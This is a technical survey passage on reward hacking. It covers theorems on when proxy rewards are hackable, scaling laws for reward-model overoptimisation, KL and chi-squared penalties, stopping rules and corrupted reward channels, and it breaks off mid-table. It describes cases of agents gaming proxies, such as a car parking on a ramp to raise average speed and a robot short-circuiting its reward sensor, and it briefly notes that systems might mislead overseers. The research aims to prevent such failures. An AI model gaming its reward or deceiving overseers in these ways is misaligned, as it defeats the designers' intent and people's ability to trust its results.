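The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally, so the intended reward is $[1, 1, 1]$. If the owner asks only for a clean attic, the proxy is $[1, 0, 0]$. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is $[1, 1, 0]$ and the pair is unhackable, because the omitted room is never worth more than a room the proxy counts. In this example, omitting rooms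 is safe as long as their total value is no greater than the value of any single room included.

This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, and another cleans the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time. The proxy $[1, 1, 0]$ gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, while the intended reward gives them 1 and 1.9. Switching from the second robot to the first therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the intended reward by 0.9.

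### Why small errors are enough

The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this holds in general. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with similar enough action probabilities. Then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other on the set must rank its policies identically. The set of all policies contains an open set, so every proxy that ranks even one pair of policies differently from the intended reward is either trivial or hackable.

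The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return depends only on its visit counts. The visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The return is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

which is linear in the visit counts. If the agent changes its visit counts by amounts $d(s,a)$, its return changes by the sum of $R(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, written $R\cdot d$.

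Each reward function can be written as a vector with one coordinate for every combination of state and action. Scaling the two vectors to length 1 gives $u$ and $v$. If they point in different directions, $u\cdot v$ is less than 1. Changing the visit counts by $d = u - v$ then changes the first return by $1 - u\cdot v$, which is positive, and the second by $u\cdot v - 1$, which is negative. So when two rewards point in different directions, there is always a change the agent could make that raises one return and lowers the other.

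The agent must also be able to make this change. Visit counts are constrained (a robot can't be in two rooms at once, for example), so the proof uses only the part of each reward that policies can affect. Skalse and colleagues show that an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts. From any policy in the open set, the agent can therefore change its visit counts at least slightly in every direction the constraints allow.

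### How much does a nearly correct proxy lose?

Suppose a robot can spend its time in two rooms and a corridor. The intended reward is 1 for each visit to either room, but the proxy gives 1 for the first room and 0.9 for the second. Both give 0 for the corridor. If the robot makes one more visit to the first room and 1.05 fewer to the second, and spends the difference in the corridor, the proxy return rises by $1 - 0.945 = 0.055$ and the intended return falls by 0.05. This pair of rewards is hackable, and it would still be hackable if the proxy gave 0.999 for the second room.

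Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so the theorem does not measure the size of the loss. In this example the loss is limited, because for every policy the proxy return is at least 90 percent of the intended return and never exceeds it. The policy with the highest proxy return must therefore achieve at least 90 percent of the best possible intended return, however the building is laid out. A proxy that gave no reward for the second room would not guarantee this, yet the definition puts both proxies in the same category.

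The theorem also doesn't address whether training would ever move in the harmful direction. If the robot has idle time, the change that raises the proxy fastest is $(1, 0.9)$, which means more visits to both rooms and so raises the intended return too. The two reward arrows are about 3 degrees apart, so a random direction that raises the proxy would lower the intended return only about one time in 60.

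A conflict arises once the robot has no idle time left. Suppose it has time for 10.5 visits to the second room, and a visit to the first room takes 5% longer because that room is further away. Spending all its time in the second room earns a proxy return of 9.45 and an intended return of 10.5. Spending it all on the first room allows 10 visits and earns 10 on both measures. Training on the proxy therefore favours the first room and loses 0.5 of the intended return. If a visit to the first room took 20% longer instead, the robot would stay in the second room, because each first-room visit would earn a proxy reward of 1 in the time it could earn 1.08 in the second. Whether the robot exploits the flaw therefore depends on how much further away the first room is.

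Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Because it is symmetric, it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high intended return, and training on the proxy would rarely find complicated policies of this kind. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They worry more about simple policies of this kind, which might appear early in training. People might then come to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the intended return.

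They therefore describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. All nine would presumably count as hackable under the theorem. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring disagreements below some size, or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them. A rival definition by Laidlaw and colleagues starts from the correlation between the proxy and the intended reward.

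### Would restricting the policies help?

The theorem applies only to sets of policies that contain an open set, so a designer could try to avoid it by ruling out enough policies. But two natural restrictions still leave an open set: allowing only policies whose return is within some margin of the best, and allowing only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, the second theorem of Skalse and colleagues states that any intended reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, the original claim fails because any non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so another non-trivial reward either agrees with it completely or reverses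 it.

To see how the theorem works, suppose the robot must choose one of three fixed timetables, A, B and C. The table shows their returns under the intended reward $(1, 1)$ and three proxies. It also includes a fourth timetable, D, which we add later.

| Timetable | Visits to the two rooms | Intended (1, 1) | Proxy (1, 0.9) | Proxy (1, 1.5) | Proxy (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | 8 | 7.8 | 9 | 10 |
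| B | (3, 4) | 7 | 6.6 | 9 | 11 |
| C | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3 |
| D | (5, 3.05) | 8.05 | 7.745 | 9.575 | 11.1 |

If the weight on the second room is gradually raised from its value in the intended reward, A and B tie at a weight of 1.5, and above that B overtakes A. The proxy $(1, 1.5)$ no longer distinguishes A from B, but it reverses no ranking, so it is unhackable. The general proof likewise turns the intended reward towards its negative and stops at the first tie. If all the visit counts lay on one line, every policy would tie at that point, which is why the theorem needed correcting.

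With only A, B and C available, the proxy $(1, 0.9)$ is harmless because it ranks them correctly. Adding D makes it hackable, because switching from D to A is the earlier change of $(+1, -1.05)$. The proxy $(1, 1.5)$ remains unhackable even though its weights are further from the intended ones, so a designer who picked the proxy with the closest weights would have picked the hackable one.

The second theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the proof constructs it from the intended reward, which the designer doesn't have in full. The finite set of policies may also be enormous. An agent with two possible actions in each of 100 states has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies. If the set is small, people could test each policy directly and would hardly need a proxy to choose between them.

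Modern training doesn't use a finite list of policies, because neural networks give actions probabilities that training adjusts by small amounts. The first theorem may not cover language models either. A language model could respond to far more possible texts than it has adjustable parameters, so the policies it can represent form a thin slice of all conceivable policies and contain no open set. Some infinite sets of this kind allow an interesting unhackable pair and others don't, and Skalse and colleagues give an example of each.

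This exception is very narrow, however. If the proxy and the intended return rise fastest in different directions at some setting of the parameters, then some small adjustment raises the proxy and lowers the intended return. The pair can therefore be unhackable only if the two directions coincide at every setting where both returns can still change. A proxy is unlikely to meet this condition when someone built it because they couldn't write down the intended reward.

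Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Validation limits which policies people deploy, so the reward need not be unhackable, but the approach is only as reliable as the validation. They also conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to people's broader values, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from their results because their definition of unhackability is so strict.

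### Errors in the agent's picture of the world

An agent with a perfect reward function can still prefer the wrong policy if it mispredicts what its actions will do. Some systems, such as MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, learn a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then train or plan inside it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a learned model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but does worse in reality.

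The visit-count proof doesn't carry over to this case because the return is linear in the reward but not in the model's predictions. An error at one step changes which states the agent expects at all later steps. Instead, the paper shows that the return varies smoothly with a policy's action probabilities, then compares the direction that improves the policy fastest in reality with the one that improves it fastest according to the model. If these directions differ at any policy in the open set where both exist, a small change to that policy produces a wrong ranking. If they always agree, the model ranks all policies correctly. The conclusion matches the first theorem of Skalse and colleagues, and the same argument gives a new proof of it. Restricting the agent to near-optimal or near-deterministic policies doesn't rule out hacking here either.

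The paper also reports that restricting the agent to finitely many policies brings no matching guarantee for world models. Its counterexample has three policies, one of which always earns the maximum reward and another always nothing, whatever the world does. Every world model ranks the three identically, so no interesting unexploitable model exists, but a wrong model also can't make the agent choose a worse policy. The paper does not determine which finite sets of policies do allow an interesting unexploitable model.

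More usefully, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes a result that accounts for the size of errors. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action. The paper proves that reality and the model never disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

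$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model that is a hundred times more accurate. A policy to which the model assigns a slightly higher return can still be worse by more than $\varepsilon$. But the proof also shows that within this horizon the model's estimate of each policy's return is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so choosing the policy with the higher estimate loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of return, which is 2 out of a possible 11 in this example.

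If a proxy reward is never wrong by more than 0.01 per step and the effective horizon is 100 steps, any policy's return under the proxy is within 1 of its true return. The policy that maximises the proxy then has a true return at most 2 below the best achievable. A proxy can therefore be hackable and still good enough. However, the designer has to know that its error is small in every situation the agent could reach, including ones that nobody has checked.

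### Too many situations to check

Nayebi (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that this knowledge is unattainable when there are many situations. The paper treats alignment as a communication problem among $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, with $M$ objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective are within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

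Nayebi proves that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of $M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. That isn't much when there are few objectives. With 5 objectives, 10 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is about 3,300 bits, ignoring constant factors. It becomes prohibitive if people need a separate objective for nearly every state. For a natural class of protocols in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually, Nayebi proves a stronger bound that also grows in proportion to $D$. If a state is only 20 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 50,000, $D$ is about $10^{94}$.

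Nayebi's claim about hacking concerns agents with limited computing power that learn about states by sampling them. Nayebi concludes that with large $D$ and finite samples, reward hacking is "globally inevitable", because the samples cover rare and harmful states too thinly. For example, if a dangerous situation comes up once in a million cases and reviewers check 100,000 cases at random, there is a 90 percent chance that they never see it. If they miss it and the reward is wrong there, they can't detect the error from their data, and a policy that gains reward from the error may then bring the situation about all the time.

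This last step goes beyond the communication bounds, which concern agreement and include no optimiser that steers towards the states people missed. The bounds are also worst-case results. They show that some objectives and beliefs require this much communication, but those of a particular application may need less. Agents that could generalise reliably from the cases they had seen would need far fewer samples. But Nayebi's agents are cooperative and report their estimates honestly, so real systems that mislead their overseers could make agreement harder.

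The two impossibility arguments rest on different assumptions. Skalse and colleagues assume a finite environment, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a rich set of policies. Their result holds even if the designer knows both rewards exactly. Nayebi assumes that people know what they want but have limited means of conveying it. In that setting, enough resources to cover every state would prevent hacking. A third family of impossibility results concerns learners whose reward readings are sometimes false.

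*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) attributes the failure of repairs to a similar structural cause. It observes that when developers fix one exploit in a language model, new ones tend to appear along dimensions nobody was monitoring, much as banks respond to a new regulation by shifting to activities it doesn't cover.

Nayebi doesn't take this to mean that oversight is hopeless. An earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025), discusses strategies that avoid the explosion in the number of states. The published version recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating oversight on the states where errors would be most dangerous. This requires overseers to know in advance which states those are, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every dangerous failure beforehand.

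## How does the harm grow as optimisation gets stronger?

Whether an agent exploits a hackable proxy during training, and how much harm that does, depends on how hard the agent optimises. Researchers have studied this by making agents more capable and by letting them move further from their starting policy.

### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

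In five of the nine cases the intended reward dropped as the networks grew, and in four of those five it dropped suddenly. In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Networks above a certain size kept their car stopped on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp never completed their commute.

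A designer who had tested only the small networks would have had no warning of this. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the intended reward wouldn't have helped much either. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found it positive in most cases, including cases where hacking occurred.

Other forms of capability besides size also mattered. In Riverraid, longer training on one proxy reward first raised the intended reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the intended reward but left the proxy reward roughly unchanged.

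Some of these results depend on what the designers counted as harm. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the intended reward includes the political cost of restricting people before infections are visible. Someone who gave that less weight might prefer the larger networks. With four of the nine proxies, making the network larger did no harm.

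Since sudden drops are hard to predict, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect them. They gave each detector a trusted policy of moderate ability and had it flag policies whose actions differed too much from the trusted policy's. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

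### Measuring distance from a reference policy

The size of a network is a crude measure of how hard it optimises. Work on language models usually measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, which is typically the model before reinforcement learning. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

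where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy give to output $y$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. If the new policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a hundred, it is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

The simplest way to optimise a language model against a proxy is best-of-$n$ sampling, which needs no further training. The reference policy writes $n$ answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To find the KL divergence, rank all possible answers by proxy score and let $u$ be the fraction that an answer beats. For the reference policy $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of $n$ answers its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Putting these into the definition gives

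$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

So the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6 nats from the reference policy, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring the harm from over-optimisation takes many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train and validate smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

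The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning formula for very small $d$, where its slope becomes infinite.

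For illustration, take best-of-$n$ with the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Answers sampled, $n$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at $d=2$ and returns to its starting value at $d=4$. Six samples achieve three quarters of the best possible gain, and the score doesn't fall back to that level after the peak until about 22,000 samples. Best-of-$n$ is therefore fairly hard to over-optimise, because each further step in $d$ takes many more samples than the last. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more gently. Whatever the coefficients, its gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-$n$. But reinforcement learning is not limited by the number of samples in the same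 way. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

This also makes KL a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

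Larger proxy models were more robust. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

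The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues' larger networks could find strategies that the smaller ones missed, such as blocking the ramp, whereas Gao and colleagues' models only wrote single answers to prompts. Gao and colleagues also tested only two policy sizes.

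Collecting fresh comparisons during training should delay the decline. If training consists of $k$ equal rounds, each with a new proxy, and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula gains an extra term $\beta d\log k$. The curve then peaks $k$ times as high and $k$ times as far from the start. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds, but they didn't test it.

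The gold model is also only a stand-in. The experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the gold model that supplies its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. If human judges can be fooled, a policy could keep gaining "gold" reward while getting worse.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Direct alignment algorithms are newer methods that train the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, did about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems better established than the exact form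 of the curve.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy learns about them only through $M$ comparisons. If its KL divergence is at most $K$, its expected gain over the reference policy is at most

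$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit comes from how rare good answers are under the reference policy, and the second from how few answers the comparisons cover. Once the KL budget $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, raising it further adds almost nothing to the gain. More data helps very slowly. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

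To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3 percent. The two logarithmic rules therefore can't be distinguished from this run, though results with larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ somewhat more clearly. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed reference policy, so the rule still needs testing with real policy training and with human labels.

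The theory predicts that the true reward levels off as optimisation gets stronger, rather than falling. The proof that the bound is nearly attainable uses as its proxy the average true reward of an answer given all the comparisons. This proxy is right on average about any answer the policy selects, so optimising it further may stop raising the true reward but never lowers it. The falls in Gao and colleagues' curves therefore come from reward models that use their data less well than this ideal proxy does.

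### When errors are extreme

Developers also use KL divergence to limit optimisation, commonly by subtracting a penalty $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the proxy reward during training (this $\beta$ is the size of the penalty, not the coefficient in the curves above). In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty acted much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score reached at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

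Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a penalty can fail if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Suppose the reference policy's chance of getting a proxy score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy copies the reference policy 99 percent of the time and otherwise produces an output that scores above 1,000. Its average proxy reward is higher by more than 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.15.

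If the policy instead scores above a million one time in 100,000, its average proxy reward again rises by more than 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. If the reference policy's chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, which is a light tail, a rise of about 10 would require a divergence of about 10 nats in both cases. With a heavy tail, therefore, a policy can raise its average proxy reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence.

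If the true value of outputs has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy can't have much more true value. All the extra proxy reward then comes from errors in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy in their theorem is no better than the reference policy, and not necessarily worse.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true value without limit. This result requires independence. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy makes errors only on outputs with true values between −1 and 1, where the errors average zero at every true value and have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so stronger selection never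 raises the expected true value above about 1.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and that with an ordinary penalty on KL divergence, both the reward and the divergence would probably keep growing. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence at a fixed value. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy trained this way can gain more by making rare hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

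Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string they found 1 percent of the time would diverge from the language model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

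These models therefore appear to have light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. This is puzzling because Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation in similar models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and value are not independent, so features that earn an answer an undeserved high score also tend to make it worse.

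A designer can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but sometimes the extreme values matter. For example, a share-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Matching the penalty to the proxy's accuracy

To decide how far to optimise a proxy, a designer needs some measure of how good it is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the proxy's correlation $r$ with the intended reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for commute times because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The paper defines reward hacking as what occurs when optimising a positively correlated proxy gives a policy with less intended reward than the reference policy.

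This definition avoids two awkward features of Skalse and colleagues' definition. It allows the proxy to be badly wrong in situations the reference policy never reaches, and it doesn't count a merely mediocre policy as hacking. But it makes the reference policy the standard of success, so if that policy is poor, an agent can do badly without counting as hacking.

To measure distance, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence,

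$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1,$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the shares of their visits that the new policy and the reference policy make to each state and action. Let $\tilde G$ be the rise in average proxy reward and $G$ the rise in average intended reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

$$G\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

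provided the new policy never goes anywhere the reference policy doesn't.

Over the reference policy's visits, the proxy is the sum of a part that follows the intended reward and an unrelated remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Moving to a new distribution of visits can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the rise in the proxy, and any rise beyond that must come from real improvement in the intended reward.

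This bound is conservative, as best-of-$n$ sampling shows. For a single prompt, $\chi^2=(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which grows roughly as $n/2$, far faster than the KL divergence. Suppose $r=0.8$ and the proxy scores are normally distributed. The bound then guarantees a gain of 0.37 standard deviations for the best of 10 answers, but no gain beyond about 20 answers. If the intended and proxy rewards were jointly normal, the actual gain would keep growing and reach about 2.1 standard deviations at $n=147$. The bound is lower because it must hold for every possible relationship between the two rewards with the same correlation.

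Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to penalise a policy for departing from a reference policy in the states it visits, not just in the actions it chooses, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin task, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are equivalent for chatbots that give a single answer, but they can differ for systems that use tools or hold long conversations.

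The table gives the median intended reward in their experiments, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
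| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in all four tasks, while the chi-squared penalty beat the reference policy in each of them. Its advantage over the usual KL penalty was large for insulin but small for the language model, where it was within the variation between runs. For each method, the figures use the penalty strength that did best on the intended reward, which a designer couldn't see in practice. The last cell is empty because the large reward model that stood in for the intended reward could be hacked with enough optimisation.

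Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best in the worst case. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, work out which of them would be worst for a given policy, and train the policy against it. The worst case has an exact formula, which in the notation above is

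$$r\,\tilde G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde G^2}.$$

Subtracting $\tilde G^2$ removes the penalty for the part of the policy's movement that was needed to raise the proxy. In the best-of-10 example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.37 to 0.40. Both formulas reach zero at the same point, so they guarantee an improvement over the reference policy in the same cases, but a different policy can maximise the new one.

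Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. It also had higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations, which is more telling because the method optimises worst-case results. In a second version, the designer lists features that the true reward might depend on, and training then shows which combination of them would hurt the policy most. Both versions need a value for $r$, and setting it too high excludes possible rewards under which the policy would do badly.

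### When to stop

A designer could stop training before the intended reward falls, instead of adding a penalty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop from the geometry of visit counts. The possible visit counts form a shape with flat faces and corners. Starting from inside the shape, training moves straight in the direction of the proxy. If the proxy is less than 90 degrees from the intended reward, both returns rise. When training reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may lower the intended reward. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so stronger optimisation is riskier.

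Suppose the designer knows that the intended reward is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. If training moves at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy, its angle to the intended reward is at most $\phi+\theta$. The intended return therefore rises as long as this sum is below 90 degrees, or equivalently $\cos\phi>\sin\theta$. Since $\cos\phi$ is the proxy's rate of increase as a fraction of its maximum possible rate, the designer can stop training when this fraction falls below $\sin\theta$.

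The robot in the earlier example had an intended reward of $(1,1)$ for two rooms and a proxy of $(1,0.9)$. These are 3 degrees apart, so the robot should stop when the proxy rises at less than 5 percent of its fastest rate. Giving up 1.05 visits to the second room for one more to the first is harmful because it lowers the intended reward. It raises the proxy at only about 3 percent of the fastest rate, so the rule stops the robot before it makes this exchange. Giving up only 0.95 visits would raise the proxy at about 8 percent of that rate, and the rule correctly allows it because the intended reward also rises.

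Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards and proxies at various angles to them. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, stronger optimisation of the proxy first raised the intended reward and then lowered it. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, which lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the intended reward.

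The rule protects the designer only if $\theta$ is at least as large as the true angle. Otherwise, the result can be as bad as with ordinary training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which may be expensive. Visit counts are also hard to compute in large environments, where a designer would have to estimate them from sample runs.

### What staying close costs

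All the penalties above discourage unusual behaviour whether or not it is good. If the reference policy writes a certain answer once in a million attempts, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of about 14 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a million. These figures are the same whether the answer is a brilliant proof or nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

Under Aouad and colleagues' assumptions, a policy within 4 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy can gain at most 2.8 standard deviations of true reward, even with a perfect proxy. Doubling that limit requires four times the KL divergence. The limit matters little if the reference policy already produces good answers fairly often and the proxy only has to pick them out, but it matters much more when the task requires something the reference policy almost never does.

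In the pandemic simulation, training with the chi-squared penalty on visits to states and actions prevented hacking, but achieved only about 11 percent of the improvement that training on the intended reward did. The best penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tried there achieved 21 percent. In traffic and insulin control, the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85 percent.

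## Can true rewards be recovered when some readings are false?

An agent that could tell which of its reward readings were false could ignore them and optimise the rest without having to stay close to a reference policy. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when an agent can do this.

### A decision process with false readings

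They extend the Markov decision process by giving each state $s$ two rewards, both between 0 and 1. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ is the intended one. The agent sees only the observed reward,

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ describes what happens to the reward on its way to the agent in that state. In an ordinary state $C_s$ changes nothing. In a corrupt state it can turn any true reward into any reading. The model covers broken sensors, software bugs and deceived supervisors, and also bad criteria like the one in CoastRunners, where the lagoon had a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. Corruption is harder to deal with than random noise. Noise averages out over repeated visits, but a corrupt state gives the same false reading every time.

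In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Suppose the house has five rooms and the robot can stay in any of them for any length of time.

| Room | Reading | True reward if only the shower is corrupt | True reward if the shower and hall are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
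| Study | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
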